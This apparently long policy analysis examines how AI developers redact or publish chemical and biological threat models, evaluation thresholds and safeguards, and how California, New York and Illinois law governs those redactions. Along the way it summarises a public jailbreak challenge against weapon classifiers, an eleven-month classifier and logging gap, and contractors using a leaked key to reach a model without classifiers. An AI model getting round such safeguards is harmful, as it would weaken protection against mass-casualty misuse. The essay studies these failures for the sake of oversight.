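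Readers can learn a little about the hidden item from its position, because Anthropic placed it among the possibilities it considers less likely than an attacker using a publicly available jailbreak. Readers can't assess that judgement, though, or tell whether any of the published safeguards would help against the hidden item. Bostrom warned that visible secrecy can suggest to an adversary that an idea is valuable, so marking the gap also carries a slight risk. But readers can see from the mark that the list is incomplete, and an outside reviewer would know what to ask about.

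The published text includes some unflattering facts. In May 2025, Anthropic listed a second layer of monitoring that checks conversations after they happen. By February, it had given this layer less emphasis because the results weren't actionable enough. It also admitted that fixing privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped. A company that used redaction mainly to protect its reputation would probably have cut that admission, although outsiders can't tell whether the redacted passages contain worse ones.

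The two documents also let readers compare one forecast with its outcome. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for at most about one day in every five to ten. In February 2026, it reported that it had not learned of any since May 2025. That is better than the forecast, but the evidence comes from searches by Anthropic and its contractors. The company notes that a search of private forums may find nothing because the searchers failed to get into the right ones.

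### Test results without the reasons for the thresholds

Anthropic published the results of its main chemical and biological tests in February without marking any redactions in the tables. For two long virology tasks, it set a threshold of 0.8 for concern about known weapons. The best scores among its more strongly protected models were 0.89 and 0.91. Anthropic doesn't explain in the table why it chose 0.8 rather than 0.7 or 0.9. In a table on AI research in the same report, it notes that one threshold came from the test designer's own judgement. A similar note on the biological thresholds would reveal nothing dangerous, and it would help readers judge how far to rely on them.

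The thresholds for novel weapons are less informative. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three, but the summary doesn't give the values. On a test of creative biology, the model scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic calls this a weak signal and says it is unclear how the score relates to any threshold.

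That last result shows why more openness would not always answer the reader's question, since the company itself may not know what score would be dangerous. In its 2025 report, Anthropic similarly said it could not quantify the overall risk using solid real-world statistics. It had therefore adopted a largely qualitative standard, which readers can dispute because Anthropic published it. The standard required safeguards to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to harm, but not to stop every conceivable attack.

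### Omissions that leave no mark

The February summary of the threat model for known weapons contains none of the ten redactions, even though it leaves out most of what an expert would want to know. Anthropic marks text that it removes from a longer version of the same document. If the longer version is also just a summary, details missing from both versions are not marked.

Anthropic was more direct about this in its 2025 report. Its policy at the time set seven requirements for the stronger safeguards. One was a compelling case that the company had sufficiently mapped out the threats and the ways an adversary could misuse the model. An appendix lists the evidence for each requirement, and next to this one Anthropic wrote, "Details of our threat models are internal only." It also withheld its evidence on models that run on other companies' systems, citing confidentiality. Anthropic published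 a short summary of the threat models, which it said was not a full explanation or defence of them.

The promise to disclose every redaction therefore covers less than it seems to. A developer could keep it fully by writing a brief report and removing nothing. An outside reviewer who received the unredacted February report would see the ten missing passages, but might still not see the full threat model. A developer could close this gap by listing the internal documents its conclusion depends on and stating which of them the public report only summarises.

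The 2025 report shows how much a developer can publish about safeguards while keeping its threat model internal. Anthropic had challenged the public to get past an early set of classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Outsiders can judge from these figures how hard the classifiers were to beat without learning how anyone beat them.

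Anthropic also listed the weaknesses of this evidence. The classifiers it later deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and had to block fewer harmless requests by mistake. Either difference could have made the deployed system easier to get past.

Other results are harder to interpret without the threat model. The classifiers that Anthropic was preparing to release blocked all the material from an internal trial on planning an attack, 72% from a virology test by outside researchers, and 65% from a public test of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic says it didn't expect to block everything in the two outside tests because their creators had left out the most dangerous questions. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether the classifiers block the right material without knowing what the threat model treats as dangerous, and Anthropic keeps that part internal.

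The chapter on novel weapons in the February report has no redaction marks either, but Anthropic had no detailed threat models to remove from it. Judging secrecy by the number of marks would wrongly suggest that this chapter is the more complete one.

Anthropic has since published some of the missing assumptions. In its July policy, it replaced "moderate" resources with the example of a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading universities. It suggested that a model might have to replace hundreds of specialists, and it chose as its baseline a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. It also lowered the damage threshold from far beyond that of COVID-19 to at or above it.

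A biosecurity researcher can now ask whether a group with less money could succeed, or whether 2023 is still the right comparison. The change also suggests that the vagueness in February was at least partly because the work was at an early stage, and that developers can publish more of a threat model's assumptions than they usually do.

### How other developers compare

Safety frameworks offer the broadest comparison between companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, which assesses how developers manage risk. One criterion is whether a company has a threat model for every type of risk it covers and publishes each one with the dangerous details removed. A framework scores 25% on a criterion it partly meets and 50% on one it moderately meets.

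Meta and xAI scored highest on this criterion, at 50% each. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA scored 25%, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver scored 10%. Microsoft scored zero. The table compares five of the companies on this and three related criteria.

| Developer | Publishes threat models | Bases thresholds on threat models | Defines safeguards precisely | Shares test results |
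|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

None of the five developers scores well in every column. Meta and xAI explain more about how harm might happen but commit to less on safeguards and sharing results. Anthropic scores highest for sharing results but low for explaining how its thresholds follow from its threat models.

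xAI describes, in five steps, how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call this the only published risk model in any of the frameworks. xAI also quantifies the harm it wants to prevent as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Other developers will find it harder to argue that an outline at this level of detail is too dangerous to publish, although they could still have good reason to withhold their own test results for each step.

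A company that publishes its threat model does not necessarily have strong protections, however. xAI's framework describes what the company is worried about but contains little about what it will do. xAI scored 5% on the criteria for safeguards and monitoring, the lowest of the twelve.

Meta's framework pairs each catastrophic outcome with a scenario and the abilities that would make it possible. The example that Stelling and colleagues reproduce is an automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, so it doesn't show how detailed Meta's biological scenarios are. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Its framework sets three aims for safeguards: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and limiting access to trusted users.

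Google DeepMind did best of the five at connecting thresholds to threat models, because it gives reasons for matching each level of ability with a level of security. But its thresholds refer to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term.

According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve companies published how likely or how severe its threat scenarios were. None set a full numerical standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Publishing such a rate would reveal very little to an attacker. Some companies may have internal targets they prefer not to announce, but others may have none.

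The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they did or how well they did it. Anthropic's score appears to predate its February 2026 policy, which moved much of the relevant material into Risk Reports. The first Risk Report names some of the experts Anthropic consulted and lists the ways an attacker might get help, so its score of 25% probably understates what the company publishes now. The scores also do not cover recent model reports, such as OpenAI's October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 or the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

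Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third overall but scored only 10% for publishing threat models, so there is no sign of favouritism on that criterion.

A company that wanted full marks would have to publish its methods, the experts it consulted and a list of scenarios, including those it had decided not to prioritise. This conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice to keep fully specified threat models within trusted networks. A complete list would let outsiders notice a missing scenario, but if it separated the serious scenarios from the rest, an attacker would not have to work out which were serious. SaferAI allows redaction, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Companies could at least publish their methods and the organisations they consulted, so that outsiders could judge how thorough the work was without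 seeing the findings.

### Fuller disclosure about real attackers

Developers can be much more specific about people who have already tried to misuse their models. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, contains case studies of operations the company disrupted. One concerns a suspected Russian espionage group that attacked more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic gives an operator's online name, names the malware the group used and lists the tasks it relied on AI for at each stage.

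This amounts to a filled-in threat model, with an actor, a route and an account of what the AI model contributed. Anthropic's working definition of uplift for such cases is how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack. The company published the cases partly so that other developers could recognise similar behaviour on their own systems.

Anthropic's report also covers biological misuse, but defenders can't act on details of a pathogen as quickly as on the name of a piece of malware, so the reasons for openness apply only partly there. But a developer could say how much training a would-be attacker had and how many weeks he kept asking, without repeating any of his questions. Those facts would be direct evidence for or against Anthropic's assumption that a novice needs weeks or months of help.

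Even detailed cases can't show how common such attempts are. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel examples and says they aren't typical. None involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The cases can show that a certain kind of attacker exists, but estimating how many there are would require counting attempts, including the unremarkable ones that a report of selected cases leaves out.

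## What outsiders cannot check

Before trusting a safety test, a reader would want to know what it measured, how hard the testers pushed the model, and which result would have changed the developer's mind. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues turned these questions into a checklist for model reports, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which they published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

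The checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. It offers only preliminary guidance on human trials such as the one Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4. It also rates how a test is reported, not how good it is, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test.

### The STREAM checklist

| Part | What the developer should report | What a reader can't judge without it |
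|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The threat model, the results that would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, a sample question and answer | Whether the test has much to do with making a weapon |
| Design and grading | Number and type of questions, origin of the grading rules, who or what did the grading | Whether the score is reliable |
| Drawing out the model's ability | Exact model version, safeguards active during the test, methods used to improve performance | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt |
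| Performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Whether a difference between models is more than chance |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test and who they were, or the reason for having no human comparison | Whether a score of 60% is good or bad |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, evidence that would have overturned it, forecasts for future models, time allowed for interpretation before release, notable disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the tests |

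McCaslin and colleagues accept that some of these details could help an attacker. They advise developers to leave such details out of the public version of the model report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. A developer may do this for any item on the list if it reasonably believes publishing that item would be against the public interest.

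A developer gets credit for the missing detail only if it follows this advice. The statement's value depends on what the third party did. "We received the grading rules" is much less informative than "we read the grading rules and think they measure the right skills".

### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these spring 2025 reports because they were among the most detailed available. The developers wrote the reports before the checklist existed, so the study shows what they were already reporting, not whether they had ignored a standard.

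For most tests, two of the researchers separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. For Gemini, only one researcher did this first assessment. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped write the checklist, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently.

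STREAM has 28 criteria, but no test had to meet more than 23 because some are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated grading.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
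| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The best practices from all three reports combined would fully meet eight of the 23 criteria and partly meet another eight. None of the reports met the other seven, even partly. The most notable omissions were sample questions, a full account of how testers drew out the model's ability, and the conditions that would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine the results into a verdict.

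Google's report shows how much one omission can matter. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts, so its chart showed little beyond steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison.) The expert scores came from published papers, so adding them would have taken Google very little effort.

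The study covers only three reports, and its authors had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But even with a full account of the benchmarks, readers would still have to judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion about risk, and that judgment depends much more on the threat model.

### Whether the test matches the threat

Even a carefully run test can measure the wrong thing. The Claude Opus 4 report includes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps towards making one. Reed and colleagues point out that readers don't know whether the questions test factual recall or planning, or whether a good answer is a broad summary or a technical one. This matters because a model that can plan might add a lot to what a textbook offers, while one that only recites facts may add little. Publishing one sample question with the pathogen's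 name removed would help readers tell which ability is being tested.

Interpreting a result also requires assumptions about the real world. Participants in Anthropic's uplift trial wrote plans but did no laboratory work. If the main obstacle to making a weapon is a lack of tacit knowledge, the trial overstates the danger.

In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey disputed that assumption. They considered the bomb-maker's case and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, and they also criticised benchmarks. They could make their argument without seeing any company's files because the assumption was already public, and anyone who disagrees can answer them.

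Both sides could also agree on what evidence would help, such as how many novices can complete harmless laboratory work from written instructions. Anthropic tried to measure this in a small trial with eight participants. Outsiders can't debate Anthropic's ranking of the other obstacles in the same way, because they haven't seen it.

In August 2026, Anthropic published another of its assumptions, an estimate of how likely an attack with a novel weapon is. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's 2025 comparison had published such a figure for its threat scenarios. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company put the chance that any one threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and that someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes, at 5% to 20% per decade.

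Readers can check how these estimates fit together. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each actor, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. The overall estimates, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000 per decade, are ten times higher, which would fit about ten such actors.

thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low. He argues that large states would be more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that the history of accidental releases makes 5% to 20% look optimistic. He also asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much help AI gives. That objection matters most for judging a model. If the figure describes a world without AI help, it doesn't show what the model adds, and if it includes AI help, it should rise as models improve. Anthropic may have good answers, but readers could ask these questions only because it published the numbers, which offer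 no help to anyone trying to make a weapon.

### Why the threshold is where it is

Anthropic's uplift trial had a published threshold of 2.8 times the internet group's average score. The internet group averaged 25%, so people with Claude needed to average 70% to reach it. The ratio between the two averages couldn't have gone above 4, because no plan can score more than 100%. If the internet group had averaged 36%, even perfect plans from the Claude group would have fallen short. Such a threshold becomes harder to reach as ordinary internet tools improve, even if plans written with the model are improving too.

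Readers can't tell why Anthropic chose 70% as its threshold for concern. Outside critics have objected that Anthropic published very little about this trial, including about why it chose that threshold, why a low score would rule out the most worrying scenarios, and how well participants had learned to use the model. The threshold matters because Anthropic relied on the trial to conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the company's stronger safeguards.

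Without the reasoning behind a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it came from a threat model or was picked to get a convenient answer. The Opus 4 case is some evidence against convenience, because the model scored below 2.8 and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway. But it doesn't show that 2.8 was the right threshold, and Sonnet 4 still benefited from that threshold.

The average score may also hide how graders treated serious mistakes. If ten steps carry equal marks, a plan with nine good steps and one fatal error scores 90% but won't work. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the grading rules, because they would show what a good plan contains. It could still say whether a fatal error limits the total score, which would help readers interpret 63% without helping anyone write a plan.

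Changing a threshold raises similar doubts. Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. According to The Next Web, a model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, and now crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In June, after the change, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

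The new wording makes the threshold harder to reach because replacing an expert is harder than helping one, but Anthropic also lowered the damage required, which makes it easier. Outsiders can see exactly what changed because the company published a marked-up copy of the revision, but they don't know whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. That depends on whether the model's help was enough for a weapon far worse than COVID-19, as the old wording required.

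The company may simply have understood the threat better by May and written a more precise definition. Less innocently, its models may have been getting close to the old threshold. thezvi expects AI companies to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks companies should sometimes relax their rules, but should need much stronger reasons when a release is pending. He also worries that the new wording covers only one way a model could help.

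The public record fits both explanations. A confidential reviewer could read dated internal drafts, which could show whether Anthropic had settled on the new definition before it saw the test results for Mythos 5. Developers could also publish their verdict under both the old and the new wording for the first model they release after a change. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so readers would benefit from such comparisons more than once a year.

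### Whether the testers got the best out of the model

Test conditions can make a model look weaker than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some developers have reported results only for models with their safeguards switched on. Such a model may score badly because it refuses to answer, and someone who later finds a jailbreak could get much more help from it than the score suggests.

The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test that asked for the one correct answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asked for every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report was published, so OpenAI couldn't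 have followed that advice. But SecureBio could find the difference because it had the questions and access to both models. If the test had been private, nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated the comparison.

In September 2026, outside reviewers working only from public evidence agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2, but they couldn't tell whether one of the automated tests had underestimated the model.

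The test involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the test. It gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. A million tokens from Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50. At the pay rates the reviewers used, two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

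Price is a crude way to compare a person with a machine. Models often do better on hard tasks when they have more tokens, and Mythos 5.1's score left room for improvement, though a larger token budget might not have helped. Anthropic could check by repeating the test with two, five and ten million tokens and publishing the scores. If they stayed flat, the original budget was probably enough. The scores would reveal very little about how to make a weapon, so fear of helping attackers is a weak reason to withhold them.

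The reviewers were also uneasy about how much the verdict depended on expert judgement. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Experts can disagree about the same evidence, as the US biosecurity board did over bird flu, so a panel of three could easily give a different answer with different members. STREAM asks developers to report notable disagreements partly for this reason.

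Public evidence was enough for the reviewers to reach a rough conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It will be less useful for a model closer to the threshold, because then a larger budget or a different expert could change the conclusion.

### Whether the safeguards cover the route

Even if a developer gets the threat and the tests right, its safeguards might be missing from one of the ways people reach the model. Anthropic found that this had happened on the platforms where contractors talk with its models and rate their answers. The classifier gap, which it disclosed in August, affected around 133 million exchanges.

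The Next Web explains how the gap lasted eleven months. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of requests that the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody could find those requests later without going back to the original transcripts. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers in its CB-1 threat model. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

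Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

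That result is reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about someone who took the job to misuse the models. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor, and that a red-teaming job would have given him what he needed. His dangerous questions would have looked like part of the job.

The staff review could easily have missed an attacker, though there is no sign that one existed. If staff drew their sample from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, they had about an 8% chance of reading any particular one. If ten of those transcripts had come from an attacker, staff would have had about a 57% chance of reading at least one, and they would still have had to recognise it as misuse.

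ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis, gives the same account of the disabled logging. It argues that an eleven-month gap that also silenced its own logs is a serious incident whatever the outcome. Both accounts depend on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't show that the figures are complete.

Publishing the threat model would not have revealed this gap, since Anthropic had the threat model and still missed the problem. Anthropic now says that it did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. Staff might have found the gap sooner by routinely sending, through every channel, a request that the classifiers should block and confirming that they blocked it. An outside reviewer could ask for the results of such checks without seeing any details about weapons.

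How worried people should be about the gap depends partly on the threat model. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi agrees that sustained help is probably riskier, but argues that an attacker may have only one or a few specific obstacles left, so a single conversation could make a substantial difference.

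Anthropic now rates the risk from known weapons in February as low, rather than the "very low" it published at the time. It also considers it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors got hold of an access key that let them use several models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, the key worked for Claude Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

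Protection against theft raises the same question, since a thief could run a stolen model without any classifiers. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic lists ten security controls but removed its caveats about six of them without identifying which six. The list therefore looks stronger to readers than to the company. Anthropic was more open about the system as a whole, which it does not expect to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown hacking methods. Its threat model for novel weapons includes secret weapons programmes, some of which might have a state's resources. These positions are consistent while its models remain below CB-2, but outsiders can now ask what Anthropic will change if a model crosses that threshold.

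### Whether secrecy hides weak work

Some outsiders suspect that developers cite the risk of helping attackers when they really want to protect a trade secret or avoid embarrassment. The three reports from spring 2025 offer some evidence, because each includes a version of the same virology test. Reed and colleagues found that Google gave margins of error for its results, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts, which Google left out. Margins of error would not help an attacker, and each company omitted something that a competitor had published.

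Carelessness or haste would explain these gaps at least as well as concealment. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies produce model reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams involved. If that is why the gaps exist, a checklist would fix much of the problem.

A developer's motive is harder to identify when it withholds its methods for getting more out of a model. Reed and colleagues think such details might help attackers or have commercial value, and the same detail could do both. A company could give the safety reason and leave out the commercial one without being dishonest. An independent reviewer could check the methods in either case, so readers wouldn't need to know which motive mattered more.

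McCaslin and colleagues also point to companies that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show why self-reported safety evidence needs checking, though they aren't evidence that an AI developer has misled the public. AI developers have a justification for secrecy that a carmaker lacks, since some of their test material could help someone kill people. This makes their secrecy more reasonable but also harder to challenge.

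Developers can reply that they already share many evaluation details with government institutes, and that they have published facts that make them look bad. The second point has persuaded at least one critic, thezvi, who was sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports at first but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company didn't have to disclose. His view assumes that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst, which he can't verify.

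*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly says that the reports are valuable for transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". Even Claude, in a review that Anthropic published with the August report, argued that the company could have described one fully redacted incident in general terms.

The evidence for weak reporting is much stronger than the evidence for deliberate concealment. Anthropic's admissions suggest that it doesn't hide everything embarrassing. They are weaker evidence about the quality of its tests, because a company can be candid about a broken filter and still have chosen a poor threshold without realising it.

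Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have checked and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never looked.

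## What the law requires and what it lets developers redact

State law now requires some of what developers publish about CBRN risk. California has required safety frameworks and model reports from the largest developers since January 2026. New York will follow in January 2027, and Illinois will require frameworks from January 2028. The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws together as a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

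The three states' laws use almost the same words to let developers redact dangerous passages, but they differ on whether anyone outside the company may read the redacted text. The European Union relies more on confidential reports to a regulator.

### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they approach capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

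A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, the first of which is expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The 50-person threshold is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The definition excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exception is hard to apply to weapons, because a new selection of published facts can be dangerous. A developer could argue that an answer built from such facts falls outside the law, and a critic could reply that a plan tailored to one person's problem is not substantially similar to the published sources.

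Developers may redact information when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

These grounds are narrower than the ones in Anthropic's policy, and California's list is closed, while Anthropic's is only a set of examples. The law has no general ground for unfinished analysis or for contracts with other companies. Martinez notes in a law review commentary that developers often license confidential information from third parties and sign non-disclosure agreements with them. The trade secrets ground covers only the developer's own secrets, so a promise to an outside testing firm probably doesn't justify a redaction by itself.

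SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. This exception could matter for nuclear risk, where Anthropic works with the Department of Energy. If a federal contract barred a company from publishing its test results, California couldn't require the company to publish them.

SB 53's requirement to explain redactions is stricter than Anthropic's promise to "aim" to justify them, though the law weakens the requirement by exempting reasons that are themselves too sensitive to publish. Anthropic gave no reason for two of the ten redactions in its February 2026 Risk Report. If that report counts as a document published to comply with SB 53, the company would have to argue that naming even the type of reason would have revealed too much.

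Developers must keep the redacted passages for five years, but California law gives no one outside the company a right to read them. The state's Attorney General could presumably demand them in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to suspect a violation, and the best evidence might be in those passages.

An employee could supply those grounds. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Developers can't use a contract to stop them. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and some of them probably qualify for this protection. But whistleblowing checks a redaction only when an employee is worried and willing to act.

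### What a summary can leave out

SB 53's redaction clause, like Anthropic's promise to disclose every redaction, does little about material that was never in the document. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and the ten topics that a framework must cover do not explicitly include threat models. A developer that summarises its biological threat model in two sentences has arguably redacted nothing, so it has no redaction to justify.

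SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A summary might break this rule if it left out a known route to a weapon and so made a model look safer than it was. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low", but it revised that rating after finding the classifier gap. Any case over the original rating would probably depend on whether it was reasonable to overlook the contractor platforms, and a court would need internal records to decide.

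The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that made a false statement would break the law but not face this penalty.

A developer could face a penalty for an improper redaction on two grounds. If the passage didn't need protection, the published document doesn't comply with the law. If the stated reason was untrue, the developer may also have misled the public about how it manages risk. Both would be hard to prove without the redacted text.

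SB 53 requires large developers to give the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Martinez notes that the right to redact applies only to published documents, not to them. But the developer writes the summary and chooses how much detail to include, so officials may learn little more than a careful reader of the public report would.

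### The inspection right New York dropped

New York came close to giving officials the full text of developers' safety protocols. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to make unredacted protocols available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General. Large developers would also have needed an independent audit every year.

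The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* removed both requirements. The governor had negotiated this amendment with legislators and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the act's whole text with one modelled closely on California's law. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain redactions and five-year storage period as California's. It gives outsiders no right to inspect what the developer stores.

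The New York and California laws still differ. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds and safeguards, while California asks only for a description of the developer's approach. New York's wording might support a demand for more of the reasoning behind a threshold. New York can also fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The amended New York act has no whistleblower section of its own, so it lacks the route that an employee in California might use to report an improper redaction.

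The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. The office may consider extra reporting requirements, including one for developers to send it their frameworks. A rule requiring the unredacted versions would restore part of what the amendment took out, though a developer might challenge it on the grounds that legislators had just removed that duty.

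California's legislators also considered mandatory audits but left them out. A July 2025 version of SB 53, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030.

### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's redaction clause but gives an independent auditor access to the redacted text. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer, a company must hire such an auditor every year. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act.

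The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the publication duties, the redaction clause and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must therefore judge whether each redaction was necessary and whether the developer explained it properly. California and New York impose no comparable duty.

The right to "reasonably necessary" materials may also help with omissions that readers can't see in the published text. Suppose a developer publishes a short summary of its threat model for known weapons and keeps the full version internal. The auditor could argue that it needs to read the full version to tell whether the summary is misleading. The developer might disagree, and the act doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute quickly.

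Developers may protect sensitive material by requiring the auditor to read it on their premises, restricting note-taking and copying, and imposing confidentiality. These restrictions address much of the concern about information hazards, since no second copy of a dangerous passage has to exist. They also make the audit slower and its conclusions harder to support later.

Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't require expertise in biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons. Someone who knows how to test a chatbot may be unable to tell whether a paragraph about a pathogen would help an attacker, or whether it's already in a textbook. The auditor could hire a specialist, but an audit that only confirmed that each redaction had a stated reason might also satisfy the law.

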